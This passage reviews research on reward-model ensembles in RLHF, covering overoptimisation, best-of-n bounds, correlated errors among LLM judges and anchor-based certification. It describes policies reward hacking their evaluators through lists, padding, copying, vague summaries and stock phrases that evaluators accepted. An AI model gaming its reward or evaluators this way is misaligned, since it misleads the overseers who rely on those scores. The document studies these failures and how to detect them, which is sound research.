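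This is a case of underspecification, in which training reliably produces models that do equally well on familiar data but does not determine how they behave on other data. As reinforcement learning went on, the reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries became less correlated, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models from different pretraining runs. That is encouraging for ensembles, because some of the errors a policy exploits are specific to one reward model.

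### Best-of-n win rates

The table shows how often T5-XXL preferred the response selected by the 3-billion-parameter reward models to an ordinary one from the starting policy. The reward models chose among 64 responses for summarization and 32 for helpfulness.

| Rule | Summaries, finetune | Summaries, pretrain | Helpfulness, finetune | Helpfulness, pretrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
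| Mean minus 1 standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

A single reward model reached 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on helpfulness. For summaries, averaging five finetuning runs added 2.0 points, and using five pretraining runs added another 2.7.

Penalising disagreement gave no further gain at this size, and on helpfulness it removed most of the gain from averaging. Conservative rules did slightly better than the mean only on summaries with the two smaller sizes of reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem there. Subtracting the standard deviation raised the pretrain ensemble's win rate from 72.1% to 73.1% at 220 million parameters, and the finetune ensemble's from 81.4% to 81.6% at 770 million. But best-of-64 is a mild test of the penalties,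 since it shifts the distribution of responses by at most 3.2 nats of KL divergence.

In PaLM-2-Large's evaluations, single reward models also did worse than ensembles on both tasks. Pretrain ensembles did significantly better than finetune ensembles on summaries, but the differences between ensembles on helpfulness were not significant.

### Reinforcement learning with weaker KL penalties

Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each value of the KL coefficient β, so overoptimisation appears as a T5-XXL score that falls when β gets smaller. These are the scores for Reddit summaries when the reward was the ensemble mean:

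| Reward model size | β | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
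| 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

At 770 million parameters, the single models and the finetune ensemble were overoptimised at β = 0.01, while the pretrain ensemble was still improving. At 220 million, all three were overoptimised, but the pretrain ensemble lost the least. At 3 billion, no scores fell, and the two kinds of ensemble did about equally well at each β. Eisenstein and colleagues still conclude that pretrain ensembles were consistently better, because they compare policies at the same KL divergence rather than the same β.

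Subtracting the standard deviation did not reliably help here either. In the clearest collapse on helpfulness, which occurred with the smallest reward models at β = 0.025, the penalty raised the finetune ensemble's score from 0.04 to 0.24 but lowered the pretrain ensemble's from 1.22 to 0.64. If disagreement had been a good indicator of the errors the policy was exploiting, both scores should have risen.

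On factual summaries, ensembles of either kind were only slightly better than single models.

The choice of evaluator also affected how much overoptimisation was visible. Even with the largest reward models, win rates judged by PaLM-2-Large fell as policies moved further from their starting point, while T5-XXL's scores mostly kept rising. T5-XXL was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it probably overrated some of the same responses.

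### Reward hacks that ensembles did not prevent

Automatic scores can miss a flaw that is obvious to a reader, so Eisenstein and colleagues looked through the policies' outputs. They identified five ways the outputs had come to differ from both the starting policy's outputs and the training data. They tracked each change during training in policies trained on the mean of the 770-million-parameter pretrain ensemble and in policies trained on each member alone.

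About 8% of the helpfulness replies in the preference data were lists, but after training on the ensemble, about half of the policy's replies were. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so when only one reply in a pair was a list, people chose it about half the time. The labels therefore do not obviously explain the increase.

The policy's Reddit summaries doubled in length. In this case the labels did favor longer summaries, because the preferred summaries in the data were slightly longer than the rejected ones. But the policy learned to write summaries much longer than the preferred ones.

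**Copying.** The longest string of characters that a summary shared with the original post also doubled. The summaries had doubled in length too, so the copied share may not have changed much, and this may partly be the same hack as the increase in length.

On the third task, the factual summaries rapidly became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A summary that makes fewer claims has fewer that the reward model can mark as unsupported.

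Eisenstein and colleagues say that ensembles failed to prevent these hacks because every member scored them as improvements. The evidence for this is weaker for lists, since only three of the five members, when used alone, produced policies that wrote lists about half the time. Suppose that three members add 1 point for a list and two add nothing. The mean then gives lists a bonus of 0.6, but the mean minus one sample standard deviation gives them only 0.05, and the minimum gives them nothing. The experiment tracked only the mean, so it can't rule out that a conservative rule would have prevented this hack.

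The problem with the factual summaries is different, because the reward models don't assess whether a summary is informative. A short, vague summary is usually consistent with its article, so the models may be right to score it highly. Disagreement about factual support would not reveal the missing criterion, and even a perfect judge of factual support would reward short, vague summaries.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the other hacks to how ensembles extrapolate. Earlier work found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between classes but underestimate it for inputs far from the training data. A policy can move its responses into this distant region, where all the ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods whose uncertainty explicitly grows with distance from the training data.

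### A model of a shared preference for length

Members can disagree more and more about a feature and still fail to stop a policy from exploiting it. Suppose that a response has true quality q and length ℓ, and that true reward ignores length. Member i gives it the score

r_i = q + (w + e_i)·ℓ.

Here w is the weight on length that all members share, and e_i is member i's own deviation from it, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of t. With many members, the mean score is q + w·ℓ and the standard deviation of the scores is t·ℓ. The mean-minus-deviation score is therefore

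q + (w − c·t)·ℓ,

which rises with length whenever w > c·t.

If w = 0.3, t = 0.1 and c = 1, every member is very likely to reward length, though by different amounts. Ten units of padding raise the mean by 3 and the standard deviation by 1, so the penalised score still rises by 2. The disagreement and the shared error both grow in proportion to the padding, so the penalty removes a third of the error however much padding is added. Removing all of it requires c = 3, which a developer can't work out from the scores.

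Using the minimum score is hardly better. If the e_i are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below zero, so the minimum score still rises by about 0.18 per unit of length. It stops rising only if some member's deviation is below −0.3, which has a probability of 0.7% with five members. Raising that probability to 50% would require more than 500 members.

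A variance penalty behaves differently because variance grows with the square of length. The uncertainty-weighted score is

q + w·ℓ − λ·t²·ℓ²,

which peaks at ℓ = w/(2λt²). With λ = 0.5 that is 30 units, or 3,000 words if a unit is 100 words. So the penalty does eventually limit the padding, but only after a great deal of it.

We can use the same weights to calculate how far reinforcement learning would move the policy. Suppose the starting policy's response lengths are normally distributed, independent of quality, and measured in standard deviations. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(score/β). If the score rises by *a* per unit of length, the average length rises by *a*/β and the spread stays the same. At β = 0.1, optimizing the mean score lengthens the average response by 3 standard deviations, while optimizing the mean-minus-deviation score lengthens it by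 2.

The model also shows why pretrain ensembles can do better without solving the problem. Split each member's deviation into a part from its pretraining seed and a part from its finetuning seed, with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.06. The squares add up to 0.1², so t is still 0.1. In a finetune ensemble, all members share the same pretraining part:

| | Spread between members | Typical error of the average weight, apart from w |
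|---|---|---|
| Single model | none | 0.10 |
| Finetune ensemble of five | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Pretrain ensemble of five | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The pretrain ensemble has a larger spread, so its penalty is larger and averaging removes more of the variation between seeds, but w stays at 0.3 in every row. These weights are illustrative, since Eisenstein and colleagues did not measure how much of the reward for length their models shared.

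### Why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic

Coste and colleagues found that conservative ensembles with a small KL penalty prevented overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues describe their own results as more negative, but the two papers' findings differ less than that suggests. In both, ensembles did better than single reward models, but reinforcement learning against an ensemble could still lead to overoptimisation when the KL penalty was absent or too weak. The remaining question is why a small penalty was enough in one set of experiments while clear reward hacks survived in the other.

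The labels are probably an important part of the answer. Coste and colleagues' gold model both supplied the labels and defined true quality, so if the proxies learned an undue preference for long answers from it, that preference counted as correct. The only visible errors were those the proxies made in imitating the gold model, including errors caused by randomly flipped labels. These errors seem more likely to differ between ensemble members than a mistaken preference present throughout the training data. Consistent with this, the variance between members started much higher when a quarter of the labels were flipped.

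Coste and colleagues used only finetune ensembles, while Eisenstein and colleagues used more varied ensembles and still found more overoptimisation. A lack of diversity can explain why finetune ensembles fail, but not why the less varied ensembles got better results.

Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score and the KL divergence during training, usually for 3,000 steps. Eisenstein and colleagues instead trained each policy at a fixed β for 20,000 steps, until it had roughly converged. They argue that a policy partway through training may not yet have reached the highest reward possible at its KL divergence, so a curve recorded during training can understate how far the reward can be pushed. But steps in the two studies are not strictly comparable, and Coste and colleagues' scores remained stable in a 10,000-step run.

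Eisenstein and colleagues also measured specific features of the text, while Coste and colleagues relied mainly on gold scores and added a few sample answers. One of those answers suggests that the gold scores could have failed to reveal a shared preference for length or repetition. When asked for an analogy to explain cloud computing, the policy trained with the variance penalty compared it to a library, then wrote four times that users could access data quickly and easily. A single answer proves little, but counting repeated phrases across all the outputs would have tested this.

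### Varying more than the seed

Reward models that differ only in pretraining seed share an architecture, a source of pretraining text and preference data, any of which could give them a common bias. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found biases that depend on which family of language model a reward model is built on. They used ten leading reward models, built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, to score single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as a request to name the greatest thing ever. The Llama models favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", more than the Gemma models did, while the Gemma models more strongly favoured words about relationships, such as "love".

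Christian and colleagues trained their own Llama and Gemma reward models with identical data and settings to separate the effect of the starting model from that of the preference data. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both. One-word answers are a narrow test, but every member of a finetune ensemble built on any one of these models would share that model's bias. Mixing the families would make some of that bias visible as disagreement between members.

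Reward models from different families can still share errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Qwen model learned to solve grade-school mathematics problems without access to the correct answers. The reward was the average log probability that four language models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, gave to "Yes" when evaluating a solution. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the average reward kept rising, as it had with a single evaluator. The experiment doesn't show that a conservative rule would also have failed, because it averaged the evaluators' scores without penalising disagreement, and one of the four evaluators was the model being trained.

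A developer who suspects a feature can train the ensemble members to disagree about it. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) did this for length in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, training five reward models on different subsets of Reddit comparisons in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. If length were the only feature and every pair differed by one unit, the fitted weights would be −1.39, −0.41, 0, 0.41 and 1.39. In the length model above, w would then be 0 and t about 1, so padding would no longer raise the score under the mean-minus-deviation rule. The rule would also penalise extra length that made a summary better.

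Fisch and colleagues instead trained the policy to maximize its worst-case improvement over its starting point, meaning the lowest average improvement given by any of the five reward models. They report that using a family of reward models made policies more robust to biased preference data.

This approach works only for features the developer has thought of. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes how developers corrected a list of known exploits. They collected responses in which a policy had exploited the reward model, paired each with a preferred response to the same prompt, and trained a new reward model on the pairs. The new model was about as accurate as the original on test data. When they trained a policy against it, scores on MindEval, their separate measure of quality, rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Most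 of the exploits they found in that run were new.

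## What agreement among evaluators cannot reveal under best-of-n search

The researchers in the previous section could detect shared errors only because they had something besides the ensemble's scores, such as a separate evaluator, a word count or the correct answers. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, an August 2026 preprint, Afrin and Shihab prove that detecting these errors requires an outside measure or a further assumption. They also derive a limit on how much best-of-n inflates the score of the response it selects. Their analysis covers any evaluators that give numerical scores, including language-model judges.

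### Shared and individual error

Write q for the true quality of a response to a given prompt. The earlier split of member m's score is then

r_m = q + b + e_m,

where the shared error b and the individual error e_m vary from response to response. Suppose that they are independent and average zero over the language model's responses, and that every e_m has the same variance. Choose the units so that one member's total error, b + e_m, has variance 1, and write ρ for the variance of b. The errors of any two members then have correlation ρ.

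Averaging the M scores leaves b unchanged but divides the variance of the individual errors by M. The error of the ensemble mean therefore has variance

ρ + (1 − ρ)/M.

Disagreement, measured as the population variance of the members' scores, contains neither q nor b, because both are the same for every member. Its expected value is

(1 − ρ)(M − 1)/M.

The two expressions add up to 1, the variance of one member's error. So for members of a given accuracy, any increase in the ensemble's error comes with an equal decrease in disagreement. With five members:

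| Correlation ρ | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

The effective size is the number of members with independent errors whose average would be equally accurate:

M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ).

It can never exceed 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.6 even an unlimited number of members is worth only 1.7 independent ones.

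If the errors are also normal, penalising disagreement is useless in this model, because the variance of a normal sample is independent of its mean. A response on which the five members disagree is no more likely to be overrated than one on which they agree. The penalty can help only if errors are larger on some responses than on others and the members disagree more on the responses with larger errors.

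### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove the limit in a few lines. Take any function h of the response that averages zero over the language model's responses. Now suppose that true quality is q + h instead of q, and that every member's error is lower by h. Each score is then

(q + h) + (b + e_m − h) = q + b + e_m = r_m,

the same as before. Everything one can compute from the scores also stays the same, including the mean, the minimum, the disagreement and the correlations between members. Adding members or scoring more responses does not help, because the argument applies to all of them.

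The function h can be large, and the scores fit the following two cases equally well. If h equals the ensemble's mean error, the mean score ranks every response correctly. If h cancels all the variation in q, every response is equally good and all differences in the mean score are errors.

Stronger assumptions offer one way around the limit. CARE, a method for combining judges' scores, assumes a particular structure for true quality and for the influences that judges share, which lets it separate the two without correct answers. But the scores are not enough to confirm that this separation is right, because adding some h to quality would fit them equally well.

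### How much best-of-n overstates the winner

Best-of-n makes shared error more harmful because it favours responses with large positive errors. Write z₁, …, z_n for the ensemble's mean errors on the n responses. The winner's error cannot exceed the largest of these. To limit the largest, Afrin and Shihab assume that each error satisfies

E[exp(t·z)] ≤ exp(v·t²/2) for every t.

Such errors are called sub-Gaussian, which means that large values are about as rare as under a normal distribution with variance v, or rarer. If the errors are normal, v is their variance, which is 0.68 in the example.

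For any positive t, exp(t · max z) is at most the sum of all n terms exp(t·z_k). Taking expectations and logarithms gives

E[max z] ≤ (log n)/t + v·t/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log n/v), where it equals

√(2v log n).

With v = 0.68 and n = 64, the bound is 2.38 standard deviations of one member's error. Squaring the number of responses to 4,096 raises it only to 3.4. With 64 responses, even an unlimited number of members with the same correlation would lower the bound only to 2.23, and searching 111 responses instead would bring it back to 2.38.

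A developer cannot calculate this bound from disagreement. A developer who treated the five members' errors as independent would estimate v as the sample variance divided by the number of members, 0.4/5 = 0.08, and get a bound of 0.8 instead of 2.4.

The bound is loose, however. The largest of 64 independent normal errors averages 1.9, and the winner's own error is usually smaller because true quality also affects which response wins. If true quality has variance 1, error accounts for about 40% of the winner's lead over the average score, or 1.2 units. Afrin and Shihab also bound the quality lost by not picking the best of the n responses, at twice the figure above. This second bound is 4.8 in this example, while the actual average loss is about 0.5.

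The bound holds even if the errors on different responses are dependent. It also holds if the search reacts to earlier scores, provided that each new error averages zero and satisfies the tail condition given everything that came before. Training a policy can easily violate these conditions, because the policy learns to produce responses that the ensemble overrates.

### If large errors are more common

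The largest error grows as the square root of log n only if the errors have sub-Gaussian tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, allow the probability of an error larger than t to fall as slowly as exp(−(t/K)^θ), where K sets the scale. Errors are sub-Gaussian at θ = 2, and a smaller θ means heavier tails. The largest of n errors can then grow as (log n)^(1/θ). Going from 64 to 4,096 responses doubles log n, so the largest error can grow by a factor of 1.4 at θ = 2, 2 at θ = 1 and 4 at θ = 0.5.

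The guarantee is even weaker if only the average squared error is known. Suppose that one response in 64 has an error of 6.6 and the rest have none, which gives an average squared error of 0.68, as in the example. A sample of 64 responses includes at least one with this error 63% of the time. If such a response is selected whenever it appears, the average overstatement is 4.2, well above the bound of 2.4 for sub-Gaussian errors.

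Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n can get worse in this setting once n passes a critical value. In their experiments on GSM8K math problems, accuracy first rose with n and then fell. They propose a method that accepts or rejects responses at random, with probabilities that limit how far any response's chance of being chosen can rise. They prove that drawing more responses does not degrade this method's performance.

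Even without knowing true quality, developers can partly check whether a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that if the scores are light-tailed, the errors very probably are too. Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the paper's experiments also search directly for token sequences with very high rewards.

### Different models make the same mistakes

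Researchers have measured ρ for real evaluators on tasks with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 language models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 13% and 33%.

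Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Some of this agreement could come from faulty answer keys, where several good models give the right answer and are marked wrong. That can't explain the results from the third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models' deviations from human ratings were still strongly correlated, and more so for accurate models.

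A model acting as a judge will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that every judge they examined tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

Several recent papers have applied the formula for effective size to panels of language-model judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used nine judges from seven model families on items with 100 human labels each. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested five small open models with two prompts each and, separately, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. *SynthAVE* (2026) covers 21 combinations of model and prompt that label e-commerce products.

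| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective size | Limit with more judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

Some of this correlation occurs because certain items are hard for every judge. Kohli therefore simulated nine judges that found the same items hard but otherwise made independent errors. Their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time on the main dataset, while the real panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%. Even when all nine real judges agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items.

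Numerical predictions can be even more correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

A panel with a small effective size can still be accurate. The three leading models in the table were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, but their majority was right on 93.3% of comparisons. A mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges but reached 91.5%, because its weaker members made more mistakes. In the formulas above, the variance of the mean error is one member's error variance divided by the effective size, so accurate members can make up for correlated errors.

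Average correlation can also be low when a group of judges fail together. Hossain and colleagues simulated this by reversing the reference labels on comparisons where judges with a strong position bias already favoured the other response. When they reversed 20% of the labels, the correlation among votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied effective size rose from 3.4 to 6.0. But only 79% of the majority decisions with the most support were correct, compared with 90% when they reversed 5%.

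Majority voting can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on questions about Colombian law, models that erred chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

### Noise in the anchor

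To measure shared error one needs an anchor, a measure of quality from outside the ensemble. An anchor usually has errors of its own. Suppose that it returns q + η, where η has variance τ² and is independent of the members' errors. Subtracting the anchor from member m's score gives

b + e_m − η.

The same −η appears for every member, so it cannot be distinguished from shared error. It adds τ² to the apparent variance of the mean error but leaves disagreement unchanged. In the five-member example, an anchor with τ² = 0.5 raises the apparent variance from 0.68 to 1.18 and lowers the ensemble's apparent effective size from 1.5 members to 1.3.

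An anchor that shares the members' mistakes has the opposite effect. If its error were exactly b, the subtraction would remove b, and the variance of the mean error would appear to be only 0.08. This is a risk when the anchor is a larger reward model trained on the same preferences as the ensemble.

Two anchors can remove the first problem. Let z be the ensemble's mean error, and let η₁ and η₂ be the two anchors' errors. If both are uncorrelated with z and with each other, then

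Cov(z − η₁, z − η₂) = Var(z).

Squaring one noisy difference would add the anchor's own variance to the estimate. Multiplying two differences with separate noise avoids this. In a simulation with four members and a true variance of 0.625, Afrin and Shihab raised the anchor's variance, τ², from 0 to 1. The one-anchor estimate rose from 0.621 to 1.626, while the two-anchor estimate stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

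Anchors may not be independent in practice. Afrin and Shihab recommend using two that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact answer checker and a held-out judge. They compared two reward models from different families, Llama and Mistral, and found a rank correlation between their scores of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the models must measure quality poorly on the open-ended prompts, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

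### What the certificate requires

An estimated variance still does not give a guarantee, because it is uncertain and says little about the tails. Afrin and Shihab handle both problems by requiring scores with known limits. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the score scale, its limits and the rule for combining members before looking at the certification data.
2. For each of N new prompts, draw two responses at random. Compute the ensemble's score minus the anchor's for each response, and take the difference between the two responses. This removes any constant that depends only on the prompt. Do this with both anchors.
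3. Multiply the two differences for each prompt, average the products and divide by 2. The result estimates Var(z).
4. Add C₁C₂√(log(1/δ)/(2N)) to allow for sampling error, where C₁ and C₂ are the largest possible differences and δ is the accepted probability of failure. Call the total V.
5. For best-of-n on a new prompt, limit the winner's error to √(2V log(n/δ)) + (c/3) log(n/δ), where c is the largest possible error.

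The guarantee fails with probability at most 2δ, counting both the variance estimate and the search. It applies to the average over prompts of the same type, and it requires later responses to come from the same distribution as the certification pairs. Both anchors' errors must also average to zero for each prompt and be uncorrelated with z and with each other.

Afrin and Shihab tried this on GSM8K with 80 prompts and δ = 0.025. They used exact answer checking as one anchor and a Llama reward model as the other. The median variance estimate was 0.017, but step 4 added 0.61. At n = 32 the limit is about 7.8, although the error cannot exceed 2. The certificate was equally uninformative for all 855 combinations of members, rule and n.

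They estimate that about 100,000 pairs would bring the sampling allowance down to the size of the variance estimate. But even if the variance were known to be exactly 0.017, the formula in step 5 would give about 5.3 at n = 32, mostly from its second term. A sharper inequality they also use would give about 2.9, which is still above 2. A useful certificate would therefore need a smaller known limit on the error as well as more data.

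### Tests with simulated and real reward models

Afrin and Shihab first checked their search bounds on simulated, normally distributed errors, using 50,000 prompts for each of 120 combinations of M, ρ and n. The average largest error reached at most 79% of its bound, the overstatement at most 56% and the loss in quality at most 12%. These simulations test the mathematics and the code, but the errors of actual reward models may be distributed differently.

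They then used five reward models: three DeBERTa models from one developer, one built on Gemma and one on Mistral. A held-out Llama reward model defined true quality, and two small language models wrote the responses. At n = 32, going from one DeBERTa model to an ensemble of four reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss in quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The four members were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, although noise in the Llama model's scores may have made that figure too low. The larger ensemble also contained different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

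A second test fixed that problem by using all 31 possible subsets of the five reward models, with exact answer checking on GSM8K in place of the Llama anchor. For each problem, every rule chose from the same 32 solutions. Of the 120 test problems, 44 had at least one correct solution. With all five members, the numbers of correct choices were:

| Rule | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Best single member, chosen on other problems | 9 |
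| CARE | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation | 13 |
| Weights chosen to minimise the error variance | 13 |

No rule did reliably better than the plain mean, and a difference of one problem means little. The five-member mean was correct 2.8 percentage points more often than single members on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it inflated the winner's score less. The variance-minimising weights were the only alternative that inflated the score no more than the mean did, so the two conservative rules gave no extra protection. The language model that wrote the solutions got only about 3% of them right, which left few chances for any rule to outperform the others.

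### Preference training on high-disagreement prompts

Afrin and Shihab also ran a small pilot on using disagreement to select training data. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with direct preference optimisation for three rounds, either on the prompts with the most disagreement or on an equal number of random prompts. A held-out judge scored the results on 120 prompts.

The version trained on high-disagreement prompts scored higher in all three seeds, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The 95% interval for the average difference runs from −0.023 to 0.069. An exact two-sided test gives p = 0.25, the smallest value it can produce with three seeds, so the pilot could not have reached significance.

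Unlike in the earlier labelling experiments, the preference labels came from the ensemble's own mean score. They therefore contained every error that the members shared, whichever prompts the rule selected. A person who labels a disputed comparison adds information from outside the ensemble.

### Four evaluators and a few known answers

The experiment in which four evaluators' average reward kept rising while GSM8K accuracy fell gives some evidence of how much outside information is needed. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (January 2026), Rentschler and Roberts first let a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model evaluate its own solutions, with the same kind of log-probability reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching that of a model trained with the correct answers.

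When training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled with stock phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer" or repeated the final answer many times. Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to acquiescence bias, a tendency to answer yes. With four evaluators the reward was smoother, but most of them accepted the same kinds of empty reasoning.

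A small number of correct answers largely prevented the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts returned to the self-evaluating model and added the true answer to the evaluation prompt for a fraction of the problems. When 10% of prompts included the answer, accuracy stayed stable through the extended training, and at 1% it declined only slightly. So few may have been enough because a log probability has no lower limit, which lets an evaluator that sees the true answer give a wrong solution a very low reward. They did not repeat the test with the four-model ensemble or on tasks without exact answers.
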